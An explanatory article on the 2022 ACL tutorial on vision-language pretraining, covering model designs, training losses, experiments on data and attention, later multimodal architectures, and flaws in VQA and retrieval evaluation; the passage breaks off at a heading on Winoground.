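# The ACL 2022 tutorial on vision-language pretraining by Aishwarya Agrawal, Damien Teney and Aida Nematzadeh

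## What was the tutorial, and what did it start from?

A vision-language model processes images and text together, for example to answer a question about a photograph. By 2022, researchers trained most such models in two rounds. They pretrained a model on a large general collection of images with accompanying text, then fine-tuned it on labelled data for one particular task. "Vision-Language Pretraining: Current Trends and the Future" was a three-hour tutorial on these models and their weaknesses. Aishwarya Agrawal, Damien Teney and Aida Nematzadeh taught it in Dublin on the afternoon of Sunday, 22 May 2022, at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a leading conference on language processing by computer. ACL (2022) listed it among eight tutorials that day and classed it as "cutting-edge" rather than introductory.

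In *Vision-Language Pretraining*, the six-page paper that accompanied the tutorial, Agrawal, Teney and Nematzadeh (2022) planned 55 minutes by Agrawal on the field before pretraining, 60 by Nematzadeh on pretraining itself and 55 by Teney on the limits of statistical learning, with 5 minutes each for the introduction and conclusions. They expected an audience of researchers who work on both images and language, along with students new to the area. Some knowledge of recent neural networks would help but was not required. They also promised that their own work would fill less than 15% of the tutorial. Ten of the 47 papers on the reading list have an instructor among their authors, which is a somewhat larger share.

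Agrawal, an assistant professor at the University of Montreal who also worked one day a week at DeepMind, was one of the two lead authors of the 2015 paper that introduced visual question answering (VQA), the task of answering free-form questions about images. She had since helped to run the annual VQA competition. Teney headed the machine learning group at the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland and had been on the team that won the competition in 2017. By 2022 he was working on how models cope with data unlike their training data, and on methods that borrow from causal reasoning. He was sceptical about the field's progress, and argued in the abstract of a talk, *Visual question answering and reasoning over vision and language*, that a general solution to VQA needs abilities that prevailing machine-learning practice cannot deliver. Nematzadeh, a staff research scientist at DeepMind interested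 in linguistics and cognitive science, studied how to evaluate models that combine images and text, and what such models learn internally.

### The argument of the joint paper

Agrawal, Teney and Nematzadeh gave three reasons for the appeal of pretraining. Researchers could gather images and text from the web automatically, so a huge dataset cost almost nothing to collect. They could train one large model and reuse it for many tasks. The results matched or beat those of models designed for a single task. However, the data was noisy, because pictures on web pages often correspond only loosely to the words next to them.

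The paper credits these results to the larger datasets and to the transformer, a neural network built around attention. For each piece of the input, such as a word, the transformer assigns a weight to every other piece, then updates the original piece with a weighted mixture of the others. In multimodal attention, the weights connect text and image, so the word "horse" can draw on the part of the picture that shows the horse. Nematzadeh's part of the tutorial addressed how much each factor contributed.

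The authors asked whether pretrained models also "learn representations that are better at capturing the alignments" between image and text, that is, whether the models connect particular words with the particular things they describe. A model might score well without doing so, and what a good score shows depends heavily on the test. In an in-distribution test, the examples come from the same source as the training data and share its statistics. In an out-of-distribution (OOD) test, they differ statistically, for instance because they come from another dataset. In a zero-shot test, the model has had no training on the dataset or task.

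The paper's last claim is about statistical learning, the standard approach in which a model learns whatever correlations best predict the labels in its training data. Some of those correlations are spurious, meaning that they hold in the data but have no bearing on the task, as when grass in the background predicts that the animal is a cow. The authors listed such shortcuts, sensitivity to shifts in the data and poor out-of-distribution performance as "inherent limitations" of mainstream machine learning, and called for alternatives such as causal modeling. This is a much stronger claim than a criticism of current models, because it implies that larger models of the same kind will not fix the problem. The six-page paper contains no experiments, so the support for this claim has to come from the slides and the papers that the authors cited.

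They brought the tutorial to a language conference because vision-language pretraining had copied its approach from language models. They thought people who had seen that approach work on text could help decide where it should go next.

### Part 1: the field before pretraining

Part 1 is known only from the outline and reading list in the joint paper. They show which tasks and models Agrawal planned to cover, but not what she said about them.

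The outline opens with practical and scientific reasons for studying vision and language but doesn't include the details. Agrawal explained them for *IFT 6765* (2022), a seminar with a very similar list of topics that she taught at Université de Montréal that same winter. The practical applications were aids for blind people, household assistants ("imagine Siri with eyes") and interactive teaching for children. The scientific reason was that vision-and-language tasks test both how well a program understands what it sees and how well it connects language to the visible world.

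The outline then lists four tasks. The examples here come from *Lecture #13* (Erdem, 2024), a university lecture that borrows much of its material from Agrawal's seminar. In image retrieval, the program receives a description, "Grey haired man in black and yellow tie", and must find the matching picture in a collection. With referring expressions, it must locate one thing within a picture, such as "The man who is touching his head". In captioning, it writes a description of a picture, such as "A group of young people playing a game of Frisbee". In VQA, it gets a picture and a question, "What is the mustache made of?", and should answer "bananas".

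Some of these tasks are easier to score than others. For retrieval, a researcher can just check whether the right picture is among the top few results. Captions are harder to score because the usual automatic measures count overlapping words and phrases, and two good captions of one picture may share few words. Erdem adds that captions tend to be generic, so a coarse grasp of the image plus a simple language model can be enough to produce a decent one. Answering a question is more demanding because the person asking decides which detail matters.

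That was part of the case Agrawal, Lu and colleagues made for VQA when they proposed the task in *VQA* (2015). Questions can be about the background or context of a scene as well as its main subject, and the authors expected success to require more detailed understanding and more complex reasoning than captioning. Earlier systems had mostly limited questions to fixed forms, according to *Visual Question Answering* (2016), a survey that Teney co-wrote. The new task allowed any question. Sample questions in NYU's lecture slides, *Visual Question and Answering*, range from "How many slices of pizza are there?" to "Does this person have 20/20 vision?", which can't be answered just by counting or naming objects.

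The 2015 dataset held about 250,000 images, 760,000 questions and 10 million answers, or roughly three questions per image and 13 answers per question. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues pointed out that many answers to these open-ended questions are only a few words long, which lets a computer mark them. *Visual Genome* (2016), which introduced a rival dataset, reported that 87% of VQA answers were single-word object names, attributes or quantities. It also criticized the existing datasets because most of their questions asked for simple recognition of prominent objects.

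How did a model of that period answer one? Take "How many horses are in this image?", which Erdem uses to illustrate the basic design. One network handles the image. It is a convolutional network, which passes small learned filters over the picture and condenses their responses layer by layer, and it ends with a list of 4,096 numbers. Another network turns the question into a list of 1,024 numbers. Often this was an LSTM, a network that reads a sentence word by word and keeps a running summary. A further network combines the two lists and gives a score z to each of the K most common answers in the training data. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

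p(answer k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

The model returns the most probable answer, such as "2", from a fixed list. Although the question is free-form, the model cannot answer "17" if that is not on the list, even when the picture shows 17 horses.

The design's obvious weakness is that it squeezes the whole picture into one list of numbers before it uses the question, and the horses may occupy a small corner. The main remedy was attention over image regions. The model keeps a separate list of numbers v_i for each region i, compares each list with the question, and computes weights a_i that add up to one. It then summarizes the image as the weighted sum a_1v_1 + a_2v_2 + …, in which the regions that matter for the question get the most weight.

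In *Stacked Attention Networks for Image Question Answering*, Yang, He and colleagues (2015) repeated this step several times because they argued that many questions take more than one step of reasoning. After each pass, the model combines the weighted image with the question and uses the result to search the picture again. For "What is the man beside the horse holding?", a model might weight the man and the horse on its first pass and narrow to the man's hand on the next.

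Attention improved accuracy modestly. *Survey of Visual Question Answering* (2017) reports that stacked attention scored 58.7% on open-ended questions from the VQA test, against 55.7% for a simple baseline without attention. The two systems differ in other ways, so attention may not account for all three points. Stacked attention led by 3.5 points on questions that were neither yes/no nor numerical, but by only 1.6 on questions about numbers, where it scored 36.6%. Our question about horses is therefore the kind that attention helped with least. One likely reason is that a weighted average over two horses looks much like a weighted average over one. The best model in the survey's table reached 60.1% overall, while Erdem gives human accuracy as 83.3%.

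Teney's winning team of 2017 had its model attend to regions around objects instead of the squares of a grid. An object detector proposed regions that probably contained something, such as a horse or a saddle, and the model weighted them according to the question. This technique, called bottom-up and top-down attention, was very widely used by the time of the tutorial, and many early pretrained models also took their image input as detected regions.

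Multimodal pooling deals with a different step, merging the image's numbers with the question's. The simplest methods put the two lists end to end or multiply them position by position. Unlike these methods, bilinear pooling directly compares every image feature with every question feature, by multiplying each number in one list by each number in the other. For lists of 4,096 and 1,024 numbers, that makes about 4.2 million products, and the classifier then needs a weight for each combination of product and candidate answer. The reading list includes a 2016 paper by Fukui and colleagues on compact bilinear pooling, which approximates the full set of products with a far shorter list, making this richer interaction between question and image practical on computers of the time.

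Compositional networks split the question into parts. In the neural module networks of Andreas and colleagues (2015), also on the reading list, the program uses the question's grammar to assemble a network from small reusable modules. To count the horses, it might connect a module that finds horses to one that counts. For "What color is the horse?", it would reuse the first module and replace the second with one that names colors. A model that has learned to find horses and to count dogs should then be able to count horses, even without having seen that combination in training. This approach was an early response to the concern, raised again in both of the tutorial's later parts, that models do badly on new combinations of familiar things.

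The 2016 survey groups methods in nearly the same way as Agrawal's outline, but has an extra category for models that look facts up in a knowledge base. According to the survey, most methods mixed several strategies. They were designed for a single task and learned how words relate to pictures mainly from that task's labelled examples. People had to write these examples by hand, an expense that pretraining on web data promised to remove.

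### The ethics statement

The joint paper ends with a page on benefits and harms. The beneficial uses Agrawal, Teney and Nematzadeh describe include a blind person asking what is on the shelf above the microwave, a child learning from a captioned picture that Dall sheep live in Alaska, a robot checking whether a laptop is upstairs, and an analyst searching surveillance footage by asking what kind of car the man in the red shirt left in.

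The authors also list surveillance among the harms, since someone could invade people's privacy by querying video from cameras in public places. They do not say what distinguishes this from the beneficial use. They warn that a system that reads credit cards and letters aloud for blind users could keep or leak what it reads. The only other risk they discuss is stereotyping. If the training data shows women cooking more often than men, a model may exaggerate the pattern, entrenching the stereotype and demeaning the people it describes.

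The authors said that the last part of the tutorial would discuss such concerns and some methods to address them. Teney's slides for that part, *Vision-Language Pretraining* (2022), briefly mention unfair bias but list the relevance of causality to fairness under "Not covered here", with three papers for further reading.

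## How did it classify the models, and what did it say made pretraining work?

Part 2 started from the success of pretraining in language processing. BERT, a language model from 2018, learns by predicting hidden words. Several groups soon built versions that also took in images. According to Nematzadeh, these early models shared the same backbone and differed only slightly in their training objectives and in how they prepared the images. In her slides, she sorts them and their successors into four designs, then adds the option of joining existing models.

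| Design | What goes in | Where image and text meet | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint encoder (ViLBERT, LXMERT, UNITER) | Image regions and words | In attention, over several layers | A list of numbers for each region and word, and a score for how well they match |
| Dual encoder (CLIP, ALIGN) | An image and a text, each into its own network | Only at the end, in a comparison of the two results | A similarity score |
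| Encoder-decoder (VL-T5, SimVLM) | An image and text | In the encoder, before the decoder starts writing | Text |
| Language encoder with visual supervision (Vokenization) | Text alone | In the training target | A list of numbers for each word |
| Frozen models joined together (Frozen, MAGMA, Flamingo) | Images and text | In added layers between a vision model and a language model | Text |

A joint encoder processes words alongside "visual tokens", one for each image region that an object detector picks out, and connects the two with multimodal attention. To use the model for VQA, researchers add a small output network, called a head, and train it on that task.

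A dual encoder uses one network to turn the image into a vector (a list of numbers) and a separate network to do the same for the text, then scores the pair by how similar the vectors are. This is enough to classify photographs zero-shot. The user writes a caption for each category, and the model picks the caption that fits the photograph best.

Encoder-decoders generate their output word by word, as a captioning model does. VL-T5 started from a pretrained language model and turned every task into text generation, using a prefix to mark the task, though separate parameters were still optimized for each one. SimVLM dropped the object detector and was trained on ALIGN's noisy web data.

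Vokenization uses images to improve a language model. It assigns a related image, a "voken", to each word of a text, and the language model learns to predict both the vokens and any hidden words. The finished model takes only text as input.

Frozen, MAGMA and Flamingo were developed in response to the cost of pretraining. Each used an existing language model and kept its parameters frozen, or unchanged, during further training. Each also added layers trained to translate image features into a form the language model could use.

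In the outline of their joint paper, Agrawal and colleagues had instead sorted the models by use into four groups: models with a separate head for each task, models that treat every task as text generation, models that help with pure vision tasks and models that help with pure language tasks. VL-T5 and SimVLM appear in two of the four. The slides' classification is more useful for explaining performance, because it separates models by where they combine image and text, which mattered a great deal in the experiments Nematzadeh relied on.

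### The training objectives

Those experiments come from *Decoupling the Role of Data, Attention, and Losses in Multimodal Transformers* (2021), a DeepMind study by Hendricks, Mellor and colleagues, with Nematzadeh as last author. They built a joint encoder closely modelled on ViLBERT and trained it on three objectives at once. Each objective is a loss, a number that training reduces. One example in the slides is a photograph with the caption "Single black dog sitting on the grass".

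For the masked-word loss, the trainers hide "dog" and the model guesses it from the rest of the caption and the picture:

L_word = −log P(hidden word | remaining words, remaining regions)

If the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69, and at 0.9, it is 0.11. "Cat" would fit the sentence equally well, so using the picture helps the model.

For the masked-region loss, the trainers hide the region that shows the dog. The model doesn't have to redraw it. It only has to predict what the object detector thought was there. If D is the detector's probability for each label and P is the model's, the loss is

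L_region = Σ D(label) · log [D(label) / P(label)]

summed over all labels. It is zero when the two agree. If the detector mistook the dog for a cat, the model would learn to predict "cat".

For image-text matching, the model sees the photograph with either its own caption or one from another photograph, and gives the pair a score s. In the yes/no version, the function σ(s) = 1 / [1 + exp(−s)] converts the score to a probability, and the loss is

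L_match = −log σ(s) for a true pair, and −log [1 − σ(s)] for a false one.

The contrastive version makes the true pair compete with n false pairs, known as negatives, whose scores are s_1 to s_n:

L_contrast = −log { exp(s) / [exp(s) + exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_n)] }

This works best with many negatives, which dual encoders can get with little computation. With 1,000 images and their 1,000 captions, a dual encoder computes 2,000 vectors and can then compare all million combinations. A joint encoder has to run each combination through its attention layers separately. Hendricks and colleagues could fit only 32 negatives into memory, even with a version that had just one multimodal layer.

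### What the experiments found

Hendricks and colleagues pretrained most of their models on Conceptual Captions, a set of 2.7 million web images paired with the alternative text from their pages. They tested the models zero-shot on Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs. Given a caption, a model had to find the matching photograph among 1,000. Recall at 1 is the percentage of captions for which the model ranked the right photograph first.

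| Model | Recall at 1 |
|---|---|
| Words attend to image regions and regions to words (coattention) | 41.9 |
| Every word and region attends to all the others (merged attention) | 40.0 |
| Only words attend to regions, best version | 33.6 |
| Only regions attend to words, best version | 31.6 |
| Attention within the text and within the image only | 16.9 |
| Simple baseline without multimodal attention | 25.4 |
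| Coattention, without the masked-region loss | 41.1 |
| Coattention, without the masked-word loss | 20.2 |

The gap between 41.9 and 25.4 can't be attributed to multimodal attention alone, because the baseline also averaged all the image regions into one vector and had no masking losses. The model that scored 16.9 is a better comparison, since it had as many parameters as the full model and the same losses. Its yes/no matching loss may have held it back a little. When the researchers gave a similar model a contrastive loss with 1,024 negatives, its score rose from 15.0 to 19.7, still less than half of 41.9. A contrastive loss didn't help a joint encoder with one multimodal layer, which scored 37.3 with the yes/no loss and 35.7 with the contrastive one.

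Multimodal attention also mattered more than size. A model with a single multimodal layer scored 37.2, higher than a 12-layer model in which only the words attended to the image.

Small gaps in this table deserve caution, however. ViLBERT scored 31.9, about ten points below the full model, despite having the same training data and nearly the same architecture. Training details presumably explain much of the difference, which almost disappeared after fine-tuning on Flickr30k, where ViLBERT scored 58.2 and the full model 59.1.

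Dropping the masked-region loss lowered the score by less than a point once the researchers had reduced the learning rate. On a second retrieval test, with photographs from the MSCOCO dataset, the model did slightly better without it (22.4 against 21.3). The slide on losses gives 40.7 for all three losses, which would make the region loss slightly harmful on Flickr30k as well, but the published figure is 41.9, and the slides on attention also give 41.9 for the same model. With either figure, the region loss made almost no difference. Nematzadeh concluded that the field needed better image losses. The masked-word loss may also already make the model learn most of what it needs from the picture, as in the example of the dog.

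The model also did not need parts pretrained on text or images alone. Starting from BERT's parameters lowered recall from 41.9 to 39.7. Replacing the object detector with an image network trained from scratch raised it to 43.4.

Larger datasets usually helped, but pretraining on SBU, a million Flickr photographs with their owners' captions, worked less well than pretraining on MSCOCO, which has only 83,000 images but captions that annotators wrote to describe them. SBU also did worse than OI-narratives, a set of 500,000 images with spoken-style descriptions. People who post photographs rarely describe what is visible in them. One SBU caption reads "King Arthur's beheading rock - right on the sidewalk in the middle of town".

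Hendricks and colleagues blamed this sort of noise. They found that 14% of caption words in SBU matched the labels of detected objects, compared with 25% in OI-narratives. But the figure for Conceptual Captions, one of their two best datasets, was only 11%. Either the measure misses much of what makes a caption useful, or the larger number of images made up for the noise.

The style of language had a clearer effect. MSCOCO's ordinary captions worked much better than long narratives about the same images. The researchers trained a language model on each set of captions and checked how well it predicted the test captions. Among three datasets of similar size, those whose language models predicted better also gave better retrieval. This suggests that zero-shot retrieval partly measures how much the training captions sound like the test captions. Fine-tuning could reverse a ranking. On Flickr30k,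 MSCOCO scored 3.8 points higher than OI-narratives zero-shot, but 2.9 points lower after fine-tuning.

The proportions in which datasets were mixed also affected results. When the researchers combined MSCOCO, SBU, Conceptual Captions and Visual Genome, sampling equally from each dataset gave a score of 37.1 on MSCOCO retrieval, compared with 26.4 when they pooled everything. The large gain is not surprising, because equal sampling showed the model far more MSCOCO captions.

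### Was it architecture or data?

Nematzadeh asked in the slides whether the results came from better architectures or larger pretraining datasets, and answered "Architecture", although the joint paper had credited both. The answer fits the attention experiments, but those held the data fixed at 2.7 million pairs. They show that architecture makes a large difference at that scale, but can't show that it matters more than a hundredfold increase in data.

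A chart in Nematzadeh's slides shows large dual encoders catching up with a joint encoder by using much more data, even though dual encoders such as CLIP and ALIGN have no multimodal attention. UNITER's four datasets held about 4 million images in total, while CLIP's dataset had hundreds of millions of image-text pairs and ALIGN's had more than a billion. Nematzadeh summed up dual encoders as easier to scale but "not sample efficient".

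So the better design depends on the available data and the task. With a few million captioned images, a joint encoder makes better use of each one. But the tutorial argued for pretraining on the grounds that web data costs almost nothing, and with that much data a dual encoder can be the better choice even though it uses data less efficiently. Dual encoders also suit large-scale search. To find one picture among a million, a joint encoder must process the query together with every picture, whereas a dual encoder can compute the image vectors once and reuse them for every later query. "Architecture" was therefore a fair answer for models like ViLBERT and UNITER, but too strong as a general claim about what made pretraining work.

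Data quality still mattered at scale. The ALIGN team collected data with the Conceptual Captions pipeline but removed its filters, accepting more noise to get a larger dataset. On MSCOCO retrieval, the filtered Conceptual Captions gave better results than samples of a few million pairs from ALIGN's data. The CLIP team used some simple rules to clean its data.

### The move towards generative models

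Nematzadeh saw the field moving towards generative models, which write text. She said that one such model can handle every vision-language task in the same way, and that these models did better on out-of-distribution VQA tests. They also aren't limited to a fixed list of answers, as earlier VQA models were, so a generative model shown 17 horses can at least attempt the answer "17".

It also makes answers harder to mark. If the expected answer is "bananas" and the model writes "a bunch of fruit", an exact-match program will reject it, though a person might accept it. The other drawback she listed was that these models inherit the biases of the pretrained models inside them. Her examples from Flamingo included hallucinations, in which the language model's priors led it to describe things that were not in the picture, and fluent sentences that got the spatial arrangement wrong.

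### Which designs prevailed

The prediction that generative models would succeed was correct, though the most successful design was closer to Flamingo than to VL-T5 or SimVLM. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual recipe as a pretrained vision encoder connected to a pretrained language model. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this the dominant approach.

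Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a typical example. An image encoder passes its output through a small connecting network to a language model with about a trillion parameters, which writes the answer. The encoder started from the parameters of SigLIP, a successor to CLIP. Dual encoders therefore survived largely as components, with developers keeping the half that processes images and attaching it to a language model.

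Developers differ on whether to freeze parts of the model. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes freezing as simple but limiting, because the encoder cannot adapt to the language task. Kimi Team trained the encoder and language model together on about 15 trillion tokens, the small pieces into which a model divides text and images. They also compared training schedules that used the same total number of tokens. Including images from the start, at 10% of the data, gave a score of 65.7 on reading text in images, compared with 61.5 when images were added 80% of the way through training, at 50% of the data. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) reports a wider shift towards introducing images early.

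Two of the 2021 findings look different in these newer models. Brown and colleagues train theirs only to predict text, so at least in their work, the image loss was dropped rather than improved. In their models the image comes before the text, and the text can attend to the image but the image cannot attend to the text. Hendricks and colleagues had found this one-way attention clearly worse for retrieval with a few million pairs, but far larger models that use it have evidently still become useful at writing answers.

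More recently, researchers have disputed whether a model needs a vision encoder. The alternative is to cut the image into small squares and feed them almost directly into the transformer that handles the text. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) trained 457 models from scratch and found no inherent advantage for those with an encoder. With the same amount of computing, both kinds predicted held-out data about equally well, and small models did slightly better without an encoder.

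Brown and colleagues disagree with Shukor and colleagues. Using a language model of 1.7 billion parameters, they measured an average of 44.4% across 16 VQA benchmarks with an encoder and 39.0% without. The gap was widest on charts and text in images, where the scores were 38.2% with an encoder and 25.2% without. Models without an encoder took about three times as much computation to catch up. Brown and colleagues suspect that Shukor and colleagues trained the encoder too slowly, and that averaging the loss over several kinds of data, including pure text, hid the difference in visual performance.

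The encoder didn't have to be pretrained or even separate. One trained from scratch along with the language model did as well as a pretrained one. When the researchers moved the encoder's 0.4 billion parameters into the first eight layers of the language model, and reserved them for image tokens, the average was 45.0%. Putting the same parameters in the last eight layers gave only 35.1%. This comparison is more careful than the tutorial's because it equalizes total computation as well as data sources, and architecture still makes a substantial difference. Data also matters. In experiments that trained models from scratch, *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) found that vision needs significantly more data than language.

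Ge, Li and Qiu (2026), in *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, found more value in pretraining the encoder. To measure how much their models used images, they replaced the images with plain grey ones. As a model without an encoder trained on 40 billion tokens, the loss on document images fell by 0.83, but replacing the images never raised it by more than 0.11, so the model had mostly learned what text documents tend to contain. With a frozen, pretrained encoder, access to the real image raised accuracy on the digits in answers about documents from 62% to 90%. Without the encoder, the image added only 2 to 3 points. An encoder of the same design that started with random parameters brought no such benefit over 8 billion tokens of training.

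These results may be compatible with those of Brown and colleagues, whose main runs used computation equivalent to between 56 billion and more than a trillion tokens of text. Pretraining could give an early advantage that disappears with longer joint training. Ge and colleagues also found that large public models without encoders used the layout of document images nearly as much as recent models with encoders did.

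Developers have not settled the matter either. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) identifies Gemma 4 12B and Inkling as the first large open models to take text, audio and images without encoders. In Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the 12B model scores 88.4 on questions about infographics. Another Gemma 4 model, which has an encoder and uses about 4 billion of its 26 billion parameters at a time, scores 89.3. The two differ in too many other ways to isolate the encoder's effect, but the 12B model is usable without one. Inkling's developers, however, gave its successor, Inkling 2 Small, a vision encoder with 292 million parameters.

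## Why did it say that test scores overstated what the models understood?

Nematzadeh's slides end with the line "To build stronger models, we need to better evaluate them first." Joint encoders had set records on many tasks, usually after fine-tuning. But a score after fine-tuning also depends on the amount of labelled data and other details of the set-up, so it is a poor guide to what a model learned in pretraining. For example, ViLBERT's ten-point deficit in zero-shot retrieval almost disappeared after fine-tuning.

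Nematzadeh suggested testing models with few or no training examples, testing them on data from a different source, and using probes, which are tests of a single ability, such as understanding verbs.

### Training on one dataset, testing on another

The main evidence on data from a different source came out in the same month as the tutorial. In *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering*, Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues (2022), with Nematzadeh as a senior author, asked whether pretrained models had learned to answer questions about images or only to do well on particular datasets. They used ViLBERT and ALBEF, a newer model that combines multimodal attention with contrastive training. They fine-tuned each model on one of four VQA datasets at a time and tested it on all four without further training. They also varied the pretraining and how the model produced its answers,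 running 128 experiments in total.

VQAv2 is the second version of the 2015 dataset. Visual Genome has no yes/no questions. GQA generates its questions from templates, and many need several steps of reasoning, such as "Is the cheese to the right or to the left of the empty plate?" VizWiz is the only one of the four that came from real use, by blind people who took photographs and asked questions about them aloud. Many of the photographs are blurred or dark, or miss the object, and 28% of the questions can't be answered.

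These are the accuracies, in percent, of the version of ALBEF that writes its answers, after pretraining on 14 million images:

| Tested on | Fine-tuned on VQAv2 | GQA | Visual Genome | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 72.09 | 50.33 | 33.39 | 34.44 |
| GQA | 50.10 | 64.24 | 23.64 | 22.80 |
| Visual Genome | 39.20 | 22.79 | 44.55 | 9.13 |
| VizWiz | 19.81 | 12.50 | 12.25 | 47.14 |

The fair comparison is along a row, where the test stays the same and only the training data changes. In every row, the model trained on the matching dataset did best. Agrawal and colleagues found the same for all their models. The smallest drop was 5.3 points, for this ALBEF when it was trained on VQAv2 and tested on Visual Genome. Training on VQAv2 instead of VizWiz lowered its VizWiz score by 27 points, even though VQAv2 has more than 20 times as many training questions. Nematzadeh's slides give a drop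 of about 26 points for this pair of datasets.

Some of that drop has little to do with understanding images. A model trained on VQAv2, where every question is supposed to have an answer, has little chance to learn when to reply "unanswerable". Conversely, after training on VizWiz, ViLBERT replied "unanswerable" or "unsuitable" to 65% of the questions from Visual Genome, which may be why ALBEF's score for that combination is so low.

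Another cause was the fixed answer list, which one version of each model in the study still used. A perfect model limited to the 3,129 answers on the VQAv2 list could score 92.9% on VQAv2 but only 43.6% on VizWiz, because the right answer to a VizWiz question is often missing from the list. However, the real models scored at least 21.5 points below such limits. Even on the VizWiz questions whose answers were common in both datasets, the ALBEF model in the table scored 52.9% after training on VizWiz but only 29.0% after training on VQAv2.

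Generative models have no such list, and in most cases their scores fell less when the dataset changed. This advantage was clearer for ALBEF than for ViLBERT. But even a generative model is unlikely to produce an answer that was rare in its fine-tuning data.

The researchers also read samples of the mistakes. Some came from answer priors. One ViLBERT model, asked what a skateboarder was wearing to protect his head, answered "helmet" when he was wearing no protection. Other mistakes came from the wording of the question. When the answer is "dog", the question in GQA is usually "What animal…?", whereas Visual Genome has questions like "Who is holding the Frisbee?" After training on GQA, ViLBERT's accuracy on questions with that answer was 47 points lower on Visual Genome than on GQA. Sometimes the model gave the wrong type of answer, such as "woman" in reply to "Is the person who is cutting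 these carrots right handed or left handed?"

Agrawal and colleagues concluded that the models were largely learning the benchmark instead of the task. The dog example strongly supports this, since a model that recognizes dogs shouldn't need the word "animal" in the question. But Agrawal and colleagues also noted that their models had seen only millions of image-text pairs, and that pretraining on far more data had made text-only models more robust. Their own results gave limited evidence that more data would help. Pretraining on 4 million images raised the generative ALBEF's accuracy by a median of 4.9 points, and going to 14 million added only 0.6, though that increase in data is small compared with the billions of pairs that later became available.

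### How to mark an answer

Some "wrong" answers in these experiments were right. VQAv2 and VizWiz have ten human answers to each question, and a program marks a model's answer by counting exact matches, after some basic tidying of the text:

score = min(1, 0.3 × number of annotators who gave the answer)

Suppose the question is "Where is the cup?", and seven annotators write "table", two write "counter" and one writes "desk". "Table" scores min(1, 2.1) = 1, "counter" scores 0.6 and "desk" scores 0.3. "On table" scores zero, because nobody used exactly those words.

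Visual Genome and GQA are stricter and accept only one answer per question. In one Visual Genome example, the accepted answer was "on table", so a model that answered "table" got zero. Scoring can also be too generous. For the VQAv2 question "Is the kite flying high enough?", four annotators said yes and six said no, so either answer gets full marks.

To see how much strict marking mattered, Agrawal and colleagues had five people judge each of ViLBERT's answers, and counted an answer as correct if at least four accepted it. They used 10,000 questions from each dataset except VizWiz, which had 1,440 after they left out the unanswerable ones. Accuracy rose by as much as 33.5 points. It usually rose more on unfamiliar datasets, because fine-tuning teaches a model the answer format of the dataset it is trained on. It also rose more for the generative ViLBERT, which had usually scored below the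 list-based version but now beat it on every test set. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar datasets shrank but did not close, so strict marking explains only part of it.

People are not a perfect standard either. In a few settings they gave lower scores than the program did, and they split three to two on 32% of the questions.

Agrawal's group then tried to automate this judgment. *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (Mañas, Krojer and Agrawal, 2023) introduced LAVE, which uses a language model to mark answers. The language model receives the question, the annotators' answers, the answer to be marked and eight worked examples. It writes a short justification and a rating r from 1 to 3, which is converted to a score of (r − 1)/2. It doesn't receive the image, and adding a description of the image made little overall difference.

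The team compared LAVE with human judgments of about 22,000 answers. People had accepted 16% of these answers even though the old rule gave them less than half marks. When the team sorted 400 such cases by cause, the most common was that the question had several good answers, followed by answers with more or less detail than expected, and then synonyms. With GPT-3.5 as the marker, LAVE's correlation with human judgment was 68.9, compared with 60.1 for the old rule, on a scale where 100 means identical rankings.

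LAVE helped most where there was only one reference answer. For one generative model on Visual Genome, it raised the correlation from 41.2 to 60.2. It helped little, or slightly hurt, with models that were more often wrong, because the language model sometimes accepted answers it should have rejected, such as "sink" for "What is this kind of sink called?" By 2023, the problem Nematzadeh had raised of how to mark generated text was therefore easier to manage, but not solved.

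### Why retrieval is too easy, and what SVO-Probes found

In image retrieval, a model only has to rank the right picture above the others. Nematzadeh's slides give the example "A person is riding a horse." If none of the other pictures shows a horse, the model can succeed without knowing what riding is.

*Probing Image-Language Transformers for Verb Understanding* (Hendricks and Nematzadeh, 2021) introduced SVO-Probes, a dataset built to remove this shortcut. Each sentence comes with an image that matches it and another that differs in the subject, verb or object (SVO). For instance, a sentence about a girl lying on grass comes with a matching photograph and one of a girl sitting on grass. The dataset has more than 48,000 image-sentence pairs and covers 421 verbs. Its words come from Conceptual Captions, the models' usual pretraining data, so that unfamiliar vocabulary would not explain their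 errors.

For each pair in SVO-Probes, the model must decide whether the sentence matches the image. This is harder than ranking the correct image above the wrong one, because a model that scores them 0.91 and 0.90 ranks them correctly but still accepts a false description. *Discovering Meaningful Units with Visually Grounded Semantics from Image Captions* (2025) scores SVO-Probes by ranking, so its results are not comparable with the original ones.

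The model that had done best at zero-shot retrieval in the DeepMind experiments averaged only 64.3%, where guessing would give 50%. All the models did worst on verbs. The best result, 69.5%, came from the version without the masked-region loss. That version had been slightly behind in retrieval, so the choice of test changed which model looked better.

The models' main fault was accepting false captions. On an older test that changes a noun in the caption, the same model accepted 88% of the false captions. Pretraining it on MSCOCO's carefully written captions brought that down to 51%. The test's images also come from MSCOCO, but the model pretrained on MSCOCO did better on SVO-Probes too. Hendricks and Nematzadeh suspected that noisy web data teaches a model to accept any caption roughly related to the picture.

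Beňová, Košecká and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Image-Text Matching*, disputed the conclusion about verbs. In the original results, the model was right about 93.8% of the matching pairs and 27.8% of those with the wrong verb, an average of 60.8%. Beňová and colleagues argued that matching is a crude test, partly because models train on randomly chosen false captions that have little to do with the image. They instead hid the verb and asked four models, including ViLBERT and UNITER, to fill it in. The right verb was among the first five guesses about 74% of the time.

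This does show that the models know more about verbs than the matching test suggests, but much of that knowledge could come from language alone. When the researchers hid the entire image, accuracy fell by only about 13 points, so the models could still supply the verb in about six out of ten sentences. That isn't surprising for a sentence like "A girl sitting on grass".

Beňová and colleagues also reported that ViLBERT scored below chance on the matching test, at 46%, and improved when they hid the image. Both results depend on how they averaged the scores. Their data had about twice as many false pairs as true ones, which favors models that tend to label pairs false. If both kinds count equally, as Hendricks and Nematzadeh counted them, ViLBERT scores 58% with the image and 52% without it.

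### Winoground

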